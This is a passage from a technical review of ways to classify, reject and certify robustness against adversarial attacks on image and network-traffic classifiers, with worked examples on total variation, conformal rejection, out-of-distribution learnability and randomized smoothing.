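All 13 attacks edit pixels, so they would belong to one family in the manufacturer's library, "pixel changes". The benchmark therefore tests finer distinctions than the manufacturer needs. Telling sticker attacks from sound attacks should be easier, since they interfere with different parts of the system.

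### Attacks on driving cameras

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested families much closer to those in the stop-sign example. They used the driving simulator CARLA to produce three kinds of attack: blur from sound waves, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that make an object detector report objects that aren't there. Their detector, also called AD², learns how pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, taken at two successive moments, normally agree. It then labels the scene as clean or names one of the three attacks, without reconstructing a clean image.

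AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. The test set, recorded on a different route from the training data, had 1,780 clean samples and 890 from each attack. An earlier detector, CyberDet, got 98.1% right on the same test with about 20 times as many parameters.

Even with a perfect score on 1,780 clean samples, the false alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%, at 95% confidence and assuming the samples are independent. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. The samples probably aren't independent, since they all come from one route.

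The attacks were also simulated, so AD² may have learned to recognise traces of the simulation software, such as its imitation of acoustic blur.

Sahu and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which would be hard to produce amid background noise. That seems plausible for two of the three attacks. The argument is weaker for the ghost objects, because an attacker who can edit the image data doesn't have to send a signal through the air.

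### Where accuracy stands

Two other recent systems identify attacks on different kinds of data. Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, sorted seven attacks on motion-sensor recordings into two groups. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, trained a classifier to identify which of eight methods was used to make hostile network traffic look normal.

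The table compares each result with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

| Study | Possible answers | Always guessing the most common | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 attacks | 8% | 80% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 17 combinations of attack and strength | 6% | 85% |
| Kocal and colleagues | 2 groups of attacks | 57% | 89% |
| Sahu and colleagues | 3 attacks, or clean | 40% | 100% |
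| Alatawi | 8 attacks | 13% | 97% |

The newest results are the best, but they don't show that the methods have improved, because every study used its own data and attacks. Alatawi made all the altered traffic by attacking a single model with one standard configuration, while Ambati and colleagues varied both the target model and the attack strength. That difference in attacks alone could account for much of the gap in results.

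How easily a classifier can tell two attacks apart depends on the data, the settings and the other attacks on the list. In photographs, for example, the system built by Ambati and colleagues often confused DeepFool with two other attacks. In network traffic, Alatawi's classifier identified DeepFool almost perfectly and had more trouble with four other attacks, including two versions of Carlini–Wagner.

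### The lowest possible error

Sometimes no classifier could tell two attack families apart any better, because they produce the same features. Suppose a classifier's only input is how blurred an image is, and acoustic and electromagnetic attacks produce low, medium and high blur in the following (invented) proportions.

| Blur | Acoustic | Electromagnetic | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
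| Low | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| High | 85% | 5% | 5% |

If the two families are equally common, the best rule is to choose the more likely family at each level of blur. This rule labels high-blur attacks "acoustic" and all others "electromagnetic". It mislabels 15% of acoustic attacks and 5% of electromagnetic ones, for an average error of 10%.

The total variation distance, or TV, gives the same answer for any two families. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the shares of each family's attacks with feature value *x*, then

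TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

where the sum covers all values of *x* (for continuous features, an integral replaces it). TV is 0 if the two families have identical features and 1 if they never share a feature value. In the example, the differences are 75, 5 and 80 percentage points, which add up to 160, so TV is 0.8.

TV limits how accurately a classifier can tell the two families apart. When the families are equally likely, calling a feature value *x* acoustic adds ½*q*(*x*) to the error, and calling it electromagnetic adds ½*p*(*x*). The best classifier picks whichever label adds less error, so the lowest possible error is half the sum of the smaller shares. In the table, those shares sum to 20%, so this error is 10%.

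The smaller of two numbers equals half of their sum minus half of their difference. Since *p* and *q* each add up to 1, the smaller shares must add up to 1 − TV. So:

lowest possible error = (1 − TV) / 2

For TV = 0.8 this is 10%, as before.

The manufacturer can change the rule to misname fewer attacks from one family, but it will then misname more from the other. If the rule also labelled medium blur "acoustic", it would misname 5% of acoustic attacks but 20% of electromagnetic ones. For any rule, the two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV, here 20%, so they can't both be below 10%. This limit holds however often attackers use each family, which is helpful because nobody knows those frequencies.

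Better features can overcome this limit, unlike a bigger model or more training data. For instance, a motion sensor on the camera might detect the vibration from an acoustic attack, which would separate the two families even at medium blur.

The formula also gives a lower bound on TV from a classifier's error rate. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% on two equally common families, TV must be at least 0.8, because no classifier can have a lower error rate than the formula allows. A low error rate on fresh test data is therefore evidence that the families are separated, subject to sampling error.

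A poor result isn't evidence of overlap in the same way, because the classifier may just be bad. Nicholson and Emanuele's network, for example, was right 55% of the time with attacked images and 85% with JPEG estimates. But they computed every estimate from the attacked image alone, so the image must contain at least as much information about the attack as the estimate does, and the network failed to use it.

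### Why a cluster plot is not enough

Researchers often illustrate the separation between attack families with a plot in which each dot is an input, coloured by family. The classifier may use hundreds of features, so they reduce these to two dimensions with a method such as t-SNE, which tries to keep similar inputs close together. Separate clumps of colour may suggest that the families are separate, but they don't prove it.

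Published plots can mislead. Goebel and colleagues show a t-SNE plot, made from the network that used pixel counts, in which the classes in one of its tasks form clear clusters. But when that network had to identify both the attack method and the targeted classifier, it attributed 75% of the weak one-step attacks on one image classifier to the other.

Sahu and colleagues found the opposite. In their t-SNE plot of features from a simpler method, only acoustic blur was separate, while ghost objects and electromagnetic interference were mixed in with the clean images. AD² still separated all four classes perfectly, using other features of the same data.

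There are several reasons why this can happen:

- Two dimensions can't preserve everything. Two families might have the same brightness and contrast but differ in a third feature, so they would overlap on a page that shows only the first two.
- The method mostly preserves which inputs are close neighbours, so a wide gap between clumps doesn't mean a large difference between families.
- The features often come from a classifier that was trained to separate these very families. If the plot includes its training data, the clumps may only show that it memorised the answers.
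- A plot doesn't give an error rate. With 300 attacks in a family, a 2% error is six dots, and other dots may cover them.

The manufacturer can still use such plots to look for problems, such as a clump that contains only night-time recordings. But to show that the classifier can tell the families apart, the manufacturer needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier labels attacks from each family as each of the families, measured on fresh attacks. With five families, there are ten pairs to check, and a high average accuracy can hide one pair that the classifier often confuses.

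### When a wrong name is dangerous

Suppose that the car chooses its response according to the name of the attack. For one family, the right response fails 2% of the time and the wrong one fails 40% of the time. If the family classifier misnames 20% of attacks in that family, the overall failure rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%

which is nearly five times as high as it would be with perfect naming. Most of the failures now come from the one attack in five that has the wrong name.

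If the right response fails with probability *r*, the wrong one fails with probability *w*, and the classifier misnames a share *c* of the attacks, the failure rate is *r* + *c*(*w* − *r*). If the car responds in the same way to every attack family, *w* equals *r*, and misnaming an attack doesn't change the failure rate. Engineers might still want the correct name when they investigate the attack afterwards.

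Using the same response for every attack family is therefore a serious alternative to using a family classifier. Suppose that slowing down and relying on the map fails 5% of the time for every family. In the example above, choosing the response by family is then better only if the classifier misidentifies the family in fewer than about 8% of attacks. Ambati and colleagues report a 15% error rate in identifying the family, and at that rate using the same response for every family would be safer.

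Alatawi's measurements show that the right response can depend on the attack. One defence retrained the models on altered traffic, and another combined the answers of several ordinary models. The table shows how often two of the attacks evaded each defence.

| Attack | Retrained models | Combined models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected gradient descent | 5% | 98% |
| A version of Carlini–Wagner | 39% | 9% |

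The same rate of confusion can do much more harm for one attack family than for another. If an operator switched between these defences according to the name of the attack, and 5% of each attack got the wrong defence, the success rate of Carlini–Wagner would rise only from 9% to 10.5%, but that of projected gradient descent would nearly double, from 5% to 9.7%.

But Alatawi also tested a defence that retrains and combines models. It stopped every attack in seven of the eight families and let through 27% of attacks in the eighth. An operator using this defence alone gains little from knowing which attack it is.

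Kocal and colleagues use an attack's group to choose a model. Their system assigns the attack to one of two groups, applies attacks from that group to stored datasets, and finds the dataset most similar to the attacked one. It then retrains the three models that resisted best on that dataset and keeps the best of them. When every recording was under attack, the attacks succeeded 16 percentage points less often than against a randomly chosen model. This is encouraging, but random choice is a weak comparison. A system that picked a generally robust model without identifying the attack's group might have done nearly as well.

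For the stop sign, the harm from confusing two attacks also depends on which one is mistaken for the other. If someone is editing the image data, the car should stop relying on the camera altogether. If someone has put a sticker on a sign, the camera is working properly and only that sign is suspect. A car that mistakes a sticker for edited data might stop unnecessarily, but one that mistakes edited data for a sticker keeps relying on images the attacker controls.

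Different attacks may warrant different responses because some do much more harm than others. In Sahu and colleagues' simulations, continuous acoustic blur cut one driving program's score from 74 out of 100 to 1.5, while a weak version of the ghost-object attack cut it only to 70. Stopping the car may be right during the blur attack but excessive during the weak ghost-object attack. These scores come from single runs on one route, though, and the effects of the ghost-object and electromagnetic attacks varied irregularly with their settings.

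The attacker can also influence how often the classifier mistakes one kind of attack for another. Someone who knows how the car responds could design an acoustic attack that looks like electromagnetic interference. If every such attack were misidentified, the failure rate in the first example would be 40%, not 9.6%. Nicholson and Emanuele didn't test whether attackers could disguise their methods in this way, but a manufacturer that relies on identifying attacks correctly for safety would have to.

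### What overlap and separation imply

Overlap between attack families weakens any claim about one family that is based on road data. Testers in the laboratory know which attacks they ran, but for attacks on the road the manufacturer has only the classifier's labels. Suppose that real attacks in one year include 10 acoustic and 190 electromagnetic ones, and the detector flags them all. The blur rule above would label about 18 of them acoustic, and more than half of those labels would be wrong. A claim that "acoustic attacks doubled this year" or "the car handled every acoustic attack safely" would then be based mostly on electromagnetic attacks.

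Overlap also makes it harder to tell a new attack from a known one. An image with medium blur is possible but unusual for both families. If a new kind of attack produced medium blur, the classifier would give it the name of a known family, and nobody would have an obvious reason to question it. Merging the two families into "sensor interference" would remove the naming errors but wouldn't fix this problem, because the merged family would cover all three levels of blur and almost any new attack on the sensor would seem to fit.

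However, overlap between families doesn't make attacks harder to detect, because two families can look identical to each other and completely different from clean images. Overlap can even help detection, as it probably did when Zaro held out DDoS but left DoS in the training data. So a manufacturer with a good detector and the same response to every attack can tolerate a lot of overlap.

Perfect separation between known attack families has no bearing on unseen ones. Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, on which clean images score close to 0, stickers close to 5 and acoustic attacks close to −5. The total variation distance (TV) between every pair is 1, so the classifier can identify all three without error. A new attack could still score 0 and pass as clean, score 5 and pass as a sticker, or score 20 and match nothing. The distances between the known groups don't limit where a new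 attack scores, and more tests on stickers and acoustic attacks wouldn't rule out any of these outcomes.

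## Flagging inputs that match no known family

The classifier that scores stickers near 5 and acoustic attacks near −5 will label a new attack that scores 20 as a sticker if it has to choose a known family. With unknown rejection, it can instead flag the input as matching no known family. Engineers can guarantee that such a classifier will rarely reject familiar inputs by mistake, but all known guarantees that it will catch new attacks depend on conditions that an attacker can break.

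### Open-set recognition

Scheirer and colleagues first formally stated the problem in 2013, calling it open-set recognition. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) credits them with formalising "open space", the region of feature space outside the training data. Assigning part of open space to a known class is risky because there is no evidence about what belongs there. Scheirer and colleagues proposed keeping both this risk and the ordinary training error low.

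An ordinary linear classifier might use one boundary at 0 and label everything that scores above it a sticker attack. Scheirer and colleagues' One-vs-Set Machine adds an upper boundary. If sticker attacks score only between 3 and 7, it labels an attack that scores 20 unknown. But it still labels a new kind of attack that scores 5 a sticker attack.

Most later methods score each input by how poorly it fits the known classes and reject it if the score passes a threshold.

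### Low confidence in the top class

A classifier usually gives each known family a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The simplest rejection score uses only the highest probability, called the top-class confidence.

Engineers can set the threshold by weighing the loss from a wrong name against the loss from a rejection, as *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) does for a network intrusion detector. Suppose a wrong name has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *λ*. If the top confidence is *p*, naming the family has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so rejection has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is below 1 − *λ*. A threshold of 50% therefore treats a rejection as half as bad as a wrong name.

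This calculation assumes that one of the names is right. For an unseen family they are all wrong, yet the confidence may still be very high. Suppose sticker and acoustic scores each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two families are equally common. The odds in favour of "sticker" at score *x* are *e*^(10*x*) to 1. The classifier's confidence in "sticker" is therefore almost 100% for a typical sticker at 5, and even closer to 100% for the new attack at 20. Its confidence is low only near 0, halfway between the families. A white-box attacker can also search for inputs that the classifier misnames with high confidence.

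### Distance from the known classes

A distance score would reject the attack at 20, because it is 15 standard deviations from the average sticker. With many features, engineers often use the Mahalanobis distance,

*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

where *x* is the input's list of features, *μ* is the average for a known class, and Σ describes how the features vary together within that class. The score is the distance to the nearest class. Engineers can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of fresh inputs from known classes fall within it.

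The score fails if the new attack lands close to a known class, which depends on the features. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, tested a Mahalanobis detector on seven pixel attacks, with and without tuning it to each attack. Without tuning, its average AUC on one image classifier fell from 79% to 39%. For projected gradient descent it fell from 92% to 13%, so the detector usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. On three other classifiers, the average fell by only 5 to 10 points.

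### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any such score into a rank. The manufacturer sets aside *n* known inputs that it didn't use for training, called the calibration set, and scores them. For a new input, it counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high, meaning they look at least as strange. If there are *k* of them, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1)

and the classifier rejects the new input if *p* is at most a chosen level *α*. With 99 calibration stickers and *α* = 5%, it rejects a new input only if at most four of the stickers look at least as strange.

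The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for independent draws from one unchanging source, but it fails if the calibration inputs were recorded in summer and the new one comes from the first snow of winter.

If the new input is a sticker, exchangeable with the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the five strangest is therefore 5%, or less if there are ties. **In general, the chance of rejecting a known input is at most *α***, for any score, even a useless one.

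The guarantee doesn't limit how many unknown inputs the classifier misses, because the calibration set contains none. A new attack that looks as ordinary as a typical sticker will get through almost every time. If a rule rejects at most 5% of known inputs, the fraction of a new family it rejects is at most 0.05 plus the total variation distance between that family and the known inputs, which nobody can measure for an unseen family. If the distance were 0.3, the rule would reject at most 35% of the new attacks and miss at least 65%.

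Even for known inputs, the guarantee holds only on average across families. If the manufacturer calibrates on five equally common families together, a 5% rejection rate could mean 25% for acoustic attacks and none for the others. Calibrating each family separately fixes this but needs more data. Limiting false alarms to about one an hour means rejecting at most 0.001% of clean frames. With *n* calibration frames, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so this rate requires at least 99,999 calibration frames. They would also have to be exchangeable with the frames on the road, which is doubtful for consecutive video frames.

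The limit on false alarms can survive an attacker if the calibration data consists of clean images, because the attacker doesn't choose them. If the data consists of known attacks, the limit fails as soon as someone redesigns the stickers, since the new stickers aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

Santillana tested a conformal method on software files, aiming for its answer to include the correct label, "benign" or "malicious", 90% of the time. Over twelve later weeks, it did so for 89.5% to 93.5% of files, which suggests that the method can handle gradual change. On a separate challenge set, where almost 99% of the files came from unknown families, its answer included the correct label for only 27% of the malicious files.

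### Overlap between known families forces a choice

In the earlier blur example, 10% of acoustic attacks and 15% of electromagnetic ones produced medium blur. If the families are equally common, the classifier's confidence in the likelier family is 60% at medium blur and 94% at low or high blur. Suppose a new attack (also invented) produces low blur 10% of the time, medium 70% and high 20%.

| Reject if confidence is below | Acoustic attacks rejected | Electromagnetic attacks rejected | New attacks given a known name |
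| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 70% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Any threshold that accepts all the known attacks also accepts all the new ones. A conformal threshold at 5% has to accept medium blur, because 12.5% of known attacks produce it, so the classifier assigns every new attack to a known family. If acoustic attacks always produced high blur and electromagnetic ones always produced low blur, the manufacturer could reject medium blur and catch 70% of the new attacks without rejecting any known ones.

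Merging the two families doesn't help, because with only one name to choose from, the classifier's confidence is always 100%.

Rejecting some genuine acoustic attacks does little harm if the car responds to every attack the same way, but more if each family has its own, much safer response.

### When detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether any method could learn to detect inputs from classes missing from its training data. The method is trained only on inputs from a known source, but some test inputs come from an unknown source. It can be designed for a given set of possible pairs of known and unknown sources, but it has to work without information about which pair applies. Detection is learnable if, given enough known inputs, the method can with high probability get as close as required to the lowest possible error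 for every pair.

Overlap between known and unknown inputs can make this impossible. Suppose half the inputs at test time come from a new attack, and the known attacks have the blur levels above. In one case, the new attack always produces medium blur, so the best rule rejects medium blur and has an error rate of about 6%. In another, it always produces extreme blur, a fourth level that no known attack produces, so the best rule accepts medium blur and has an error rate of zero. The training data are identical in both cases, so collecting more would not help a method choose between the rules. A method that accepts medium blur has a 50% error rate in the first case, and a method that rejects it has an error rate of about 6% in the second.

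Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap, disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite set of training inputs is consistent with infinitely many arrangements of known and unknown sources, and an input that is safe to accept under one arrangement can be an attack under another. Garov and Chaudhuri then looked for extra assumptions that make detection learnable.

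| Assumption | Learnable? | Can the required sample size be fixed in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known and unknown inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| There is a gap of at least a fixed size between them | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and at least one kind has a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a size limit |
| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex (has no holes or dents) | No, with two or more features | No |
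| As above, and the known inputs also have a density | Yes | No, even with a size limit |

The last column matters for a test plan because, where the answer is no, the manufacturer can't say beforehand how much data it needs, though it may eventually collect enough.

The easiest assumption to picture is a gap, where every unknown input is more than a distance *τ* from every known one. A method can then accept anything within *τ* of a training input and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training data fill the known region. Filling that region may take a lot of data, since ten features with ten levels each already give ten billion combinations.

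Attackers have an incentive to make new attacks resemble known inputs. Small pixel changes keep an attack close to the clean image it started from, and an attacker who knows the features can search for an input within *τ* of a known one. The assumption that new attacks will lie farther than *τ* from known inputs therefore needs evidence about what attackers can do.

Theorists see grounds for optimism in ordinary use. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, or because the samples are "average-case". These explanations offer little assurance against an attacker who is looking for the worst case.

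### A guarantee for unknown categories

Liu and colleagues do guarantee a detection rate for unknown categories, but their method needs more data. Their example is a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples, where some insects belong to species missing from the training set. The program gets a clean set containing only known species and an unlabelled set that mixes known and unknown ones.

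Suppose 10% of the mixed set is unknown. At some threshold, 90% of the clean set and 82% of the mixed set score below it. The known insects in the mixed set account for 0.9 × 90% = 81 points of that 82%. The remaining point comes from the unknown insects, which make up a tenth of the set, so 10% of them score below the threshold. The program therefore detects 90% of the unknown insects, with a false alarm rate of 10%, although nobody has labelled a single one. In general, if *u* is the unknown share, and *K*, *M* and *U* are the fractions of known, mixed and unknown inputs below the threshold,

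*U* = (*M* − (1 − *u*)*K*) / *u*

The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimate of *U* is no more than a target *q*. To guarantee a miss rate of at most *q* + *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, each set must contain more than

½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − *δ*))) × (1/*ε*)² × ((2 − *u*)/*u*)²

inputs. To guarantee 90% detection with 95% confidence, using *q* = *ε* = 5%, each set needs about 7,900 inputs if half the mixed set is unknown, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, it would need about 350 billion.

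The guarantee requires only an upper limit on *u*, not its exact value, but a loose limit makes the algorithm flag many known inputs. If the limit is twice the true share, the formula above implies that the algorithm must flag at least 90% of known inputs when *q* is 5%, even with unlimited data and a perfect anomaly score. If the limit is only 10% too high, it may have to flag 45%.

Four of the conditions are reasonable for insects but not for attackers:

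- The mixed set must contain the unknown category. An attacker can save a new method until after the manufacturer has collected its data.
- Future unknown inputs must come from the same source as those in the mixed set. Their share may change, but their kind may not. An attacker can switch methods.
- Someone must know an upper limit on the unknown share. Biologists can estimate one from experience or by inspecting a sample, whereas an attacker decides how often to attack.
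- If the manufacturer uses an upper limit instead of the exact share, unknown inputs must tend to score as more anomalous than known ones. An attacker who knows the score can aim for the opposite, as with the simple detectors that Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked directly.

The method could still help with an attack that is already in use but nobody has identified. If road recordings contain enough examples of the attack and the attackers keep using the same technique, the manufacturer could set a threshold that catches most of these attacks.

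### Unknown rejection on excluded attack families

Santillana's VX-One is a small neural network for screening network traffic. One output estimates whether a connection is an attack, and another classifies the attack family. If the top confidence is below 50%, the system outputs "unknown". Santillana left out nine attack families from the UNSW-NB15 dataset, one at a time.

| Excluded family | AUC for detecting it as an attack | Labelled "unknown" |
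| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis | 99.9% | 92% |
| Backdoor | 99.9% | 63% |
| Generic | 99.6% | 50% |
| Shellcode | 96.9% | 42% |
| Fuzzing | 85.2% | 28% |
| Reconnaissance | 95.2% | 28% |
| Worms | 98.7% | 23% |
| Exploitation | 95.5% | 8% |
| Denial of service | 99.4% | 3% |

Detecting an attack and recognising it as new are different tasks. VX-One separated denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly, but labelled only 3% of the attacks "unknown". Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test set had only 44 worms.

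On average, VX-One labelled 37.5% of attacks from excluded families "unknown" and assigned 55% to another family. Raising the threshold to 99% changed these figures to 97.3% and 0.7%. At that threshold, VX-One would presumably also label many known attacks "unknown", since it was not very good at naming them.

No threshold worked on CIC-IDS2017, the dataset in Zaro's main experiment. With a 50% confidence threshold, VX-One labelled almost no excluded attacks "unknown", and even at 99% it gave only 17.8% of them that label. It confidently classified most of the rest as normal traffic. In five of the seven excluded families, its median confidence was at least 99.9%. A threshold that works in one setting can therefore fail in another, even with the same design.

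Adding "unknown" to the list of answers doesn't solve the problem either. Santillana gave this option to Jev, the commercial model that did well on web attacks, and Jev answered "unknown" for 0.35% of connections. Jev's performance on this kind of data was close to chance anyway.

Training on examples of the new family helped. After Santillana retrained VX-One to be unsure about the excluded attacks, the average share of them labelled "unknown" on UNSW-NB15 rose from 37.5% to 87.9%, with little loss in naming known attacks. Random variations on known traffic did not have this effect. Retraining on examples of a new family could be useful after the first incident, but the family is no longer unseen by then.

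### Accuracy on known classes

Vaze and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that image classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were generally better at recognising images from new ones. If the same held for attacks, the manufacturer could improve its rejection of unknown families just by building a more accurate family classifier.

Later results on network attacks give little support for the idea that models better at naming known families are also better at flagging unknown ones. Of four models that Santillana compared on UNSW-NB15, a random forest was the worst at naming known families but labelled the most excluded attacks "unknown", with a median of 80%, compared with 40% for XGBoost, which was the best at naming known families. The random forest may simply be less confident about everything, including known attacks. VX-One was much better at naming known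 families on CIC-IDS2017 than on UNSW-NB15, yet it almost never output "unknown" on CIC-IDS2017. Zaro's basic version of unknown rejection was no more predictable, since it helped XGBoost but hurt the random forest.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Vaze and colleagues studied new categories of ordinary images, which nobody had designed to resemble the known ones.

### Testing batches instead of single inputs

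Another approach is to test a group of inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses features from inside the classifier to compare a batch of recent images with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the features spread and how they respond to small random noise. It then shuffles the two sets together many times, recalculating the difference each time, and raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

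If the batch is clean and exchangeable with the reference set, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%. Like a conformal threshold, this guarantee limits only false alarms. But a batch contains more evidence than a single image. On CIFAR-10, the test detected nearly every batch of ten images attacked with projected gradient descent. The test still detected 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20 when Zhou and colleagues designed the attack to evade it.

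However, attackers can hide attacked inputs among clean ones. In batches of 50 images, the test detected 90% of those with 20 attacked images but only 35% of those with 10. Harmless changes in the data can also trigger the test, and it isn't designed to detect attacks that leave both of its measurements unchanged.

The test seems better suited to a server that receives many separate images than to a car. Frames from one approach to a stop sign are nearly identical, so they aren't exchangeable with a varied reference set. Even if they were, one test a second at a 5% false alarm rate could produce 180 false alarms an hour.

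### Zero-shot detection with CLIP

Krakover and colleagues tried to avoid training on attacks. They used CLIP, a vision-language model, to score each image against ten descriptions such as "An image with noise". They used 200 clean images to work out how these scores normally vary together, then combined each new image's ten scores into one.

Across four image classifiers, the AUC was 83% to 99.8% for five attacks, but 63% to 86% for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP is sensitive to noise. The changes made by the first five attacks look like noise, whereas those made by the other two tend to follow edges already in the picture. A new attack family whose changes don't look like noise could be as hard to detect as those two.

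The detector is "zero-shot" in that it was not trained on attacked images, but known attacks still influenced its design. Krakover and colleagues chose the descriptions by hand based on how well they worked on validation data, and used attacked images to choose how to combine the scores. The similar phrase "A noisy image" was useless against all seven attacks. These attacks targeted the image classifiers, so the results don't show how the detector would cope with an attacker who also targets CLIP.

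## Guarantees over a set of changes instead of a list of attacks

A different approach is to prove that no change to the image within stated limits can alter the classifier's answer. Those limits define a perturbation set, such as every image that differs from the original only inside one small square.

A library test supports the claim that the tested attacks fail, while a proof over a perturbation set supports the claim that no change within that set succeeds. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that, for patch attacks, future adaptive attacks can't break such a guarantee because it already covers every attack in the set. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how a change is produced. If a sound wave and a gradient attack produce the same pixel values, they count as the same change in the proof.

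But the proof covers nothing outside the set, and the sets that researchers can handle are small.

### Randomized smoothing

Most proofs need a measure of how much an image has changed. A common choice is to square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and each colour pixel has three.

Randomized smoothing uses this measure and works with almost any classifier. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the basic idea, which is to replace the classifier's answer with its most common answer on noisy copies of the image:

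1. Make many copies of the image, and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the labels.
3. Return the most common label.
4. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound *p*₁ on the probability of that label and an upper bound *p*₂ on the probability of the runner-up.
5. Calculate the certified radius, the size of change below which the answer can't change.

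The formula for the radius, as given by Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, is

*r* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and "stop" has a probability of at least 99%. The runner-up then has at most 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

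This works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the attacker moves it by a distance *d*, the new cloud still overlaps the old one, which limits how far the share of copies labelled "stop" can fall. In the worst case, it falls from *p*₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. With *σ* = 0.5, a change of 0.5 can reduce 99% to 91%, and a change of 1 can reduce it to 63%. A change of 1.16 can reduce it to 50%, and another label could then win.

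The guarantee is statistical, since the bounds come from a sample of noisy copies. If the classifier labels all 300 copies "stop", the lower bound is 99% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for 300 attacks without a miss. At 30 frames a second, the classifier has to run 9,000 times a second. Adding more copies helps little, since even with 100,000 copies, all labelled "stop", the radius would be only about 2.0.

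### How small the radius is

A 10 by 10 pixel colour patch contains 300 values. If the attacker changes each of them from 0 to 1, the L2 distance from the original image is √300, or about 17.3. A certificate with an L2 radius of 1.16 doesn't cover this patch. It doesn't even cover changing one pixel from black to white, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

Increasing the noise doesn't solve the problem, because no classifier could read a sign through the amount required. To get a radius of 17.3 with the same 99%, *σ* would have to be about 7.4, more than seven times the whole range from black to white.

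The radius is also small for changes spread over the whole image. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. If an attacker changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one level, the total change is 1.52, again outside the certificate. These changes might not fool the classifier, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that they won't.

Testing a smoothed classifier with real attacks can show how conservative its certificates are. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a network intrusion detector this way. In every test, the detector resisted more attacks than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. However, the attacks were designed to fool a different model, so a stronger attacker might narrow that gap.

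Researchers have also extended smoothing to other sets of changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work on rotations, translations and other changes that alter an image's meaning or appearance. A rotated sign can differ from the original in almost every pixel, so limiting the angle makes more sense than limiting the total pixel change.

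### Networks with a built-in limit

Sampling isn't the only way to get a certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks whose design limits how fast their output scores can change. If the limit is *L*, a change of size *d* to the image moves the scores by at most *L* × *d*. The certified radius is then

*r* = (top score − second score) / (*L*√2)

If *L* is 1 and the scores for "stop" and "yield" are 3 and 1, the radius is about 1.41. Computing the radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is certain instead of statistical.

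Engineers can calculate a limit for many ordinary networks by multiplying the limits of their layers, but the result is usually so large that the radius is close to zero. They therefore have to build each layer with a small limit and train the network to keep the top two scores far apart.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly and whose label provably stays the same under every change in the set. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network in the paper's comparison. At a radius of 0.14, a separately trained network reached 41.2%.

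This is real progress, but the networks lose accuracy on unattacked images. The network trained for a radius of 1 classified 41% of them correctly, whereas good ordinary classifiers exceed 80%.

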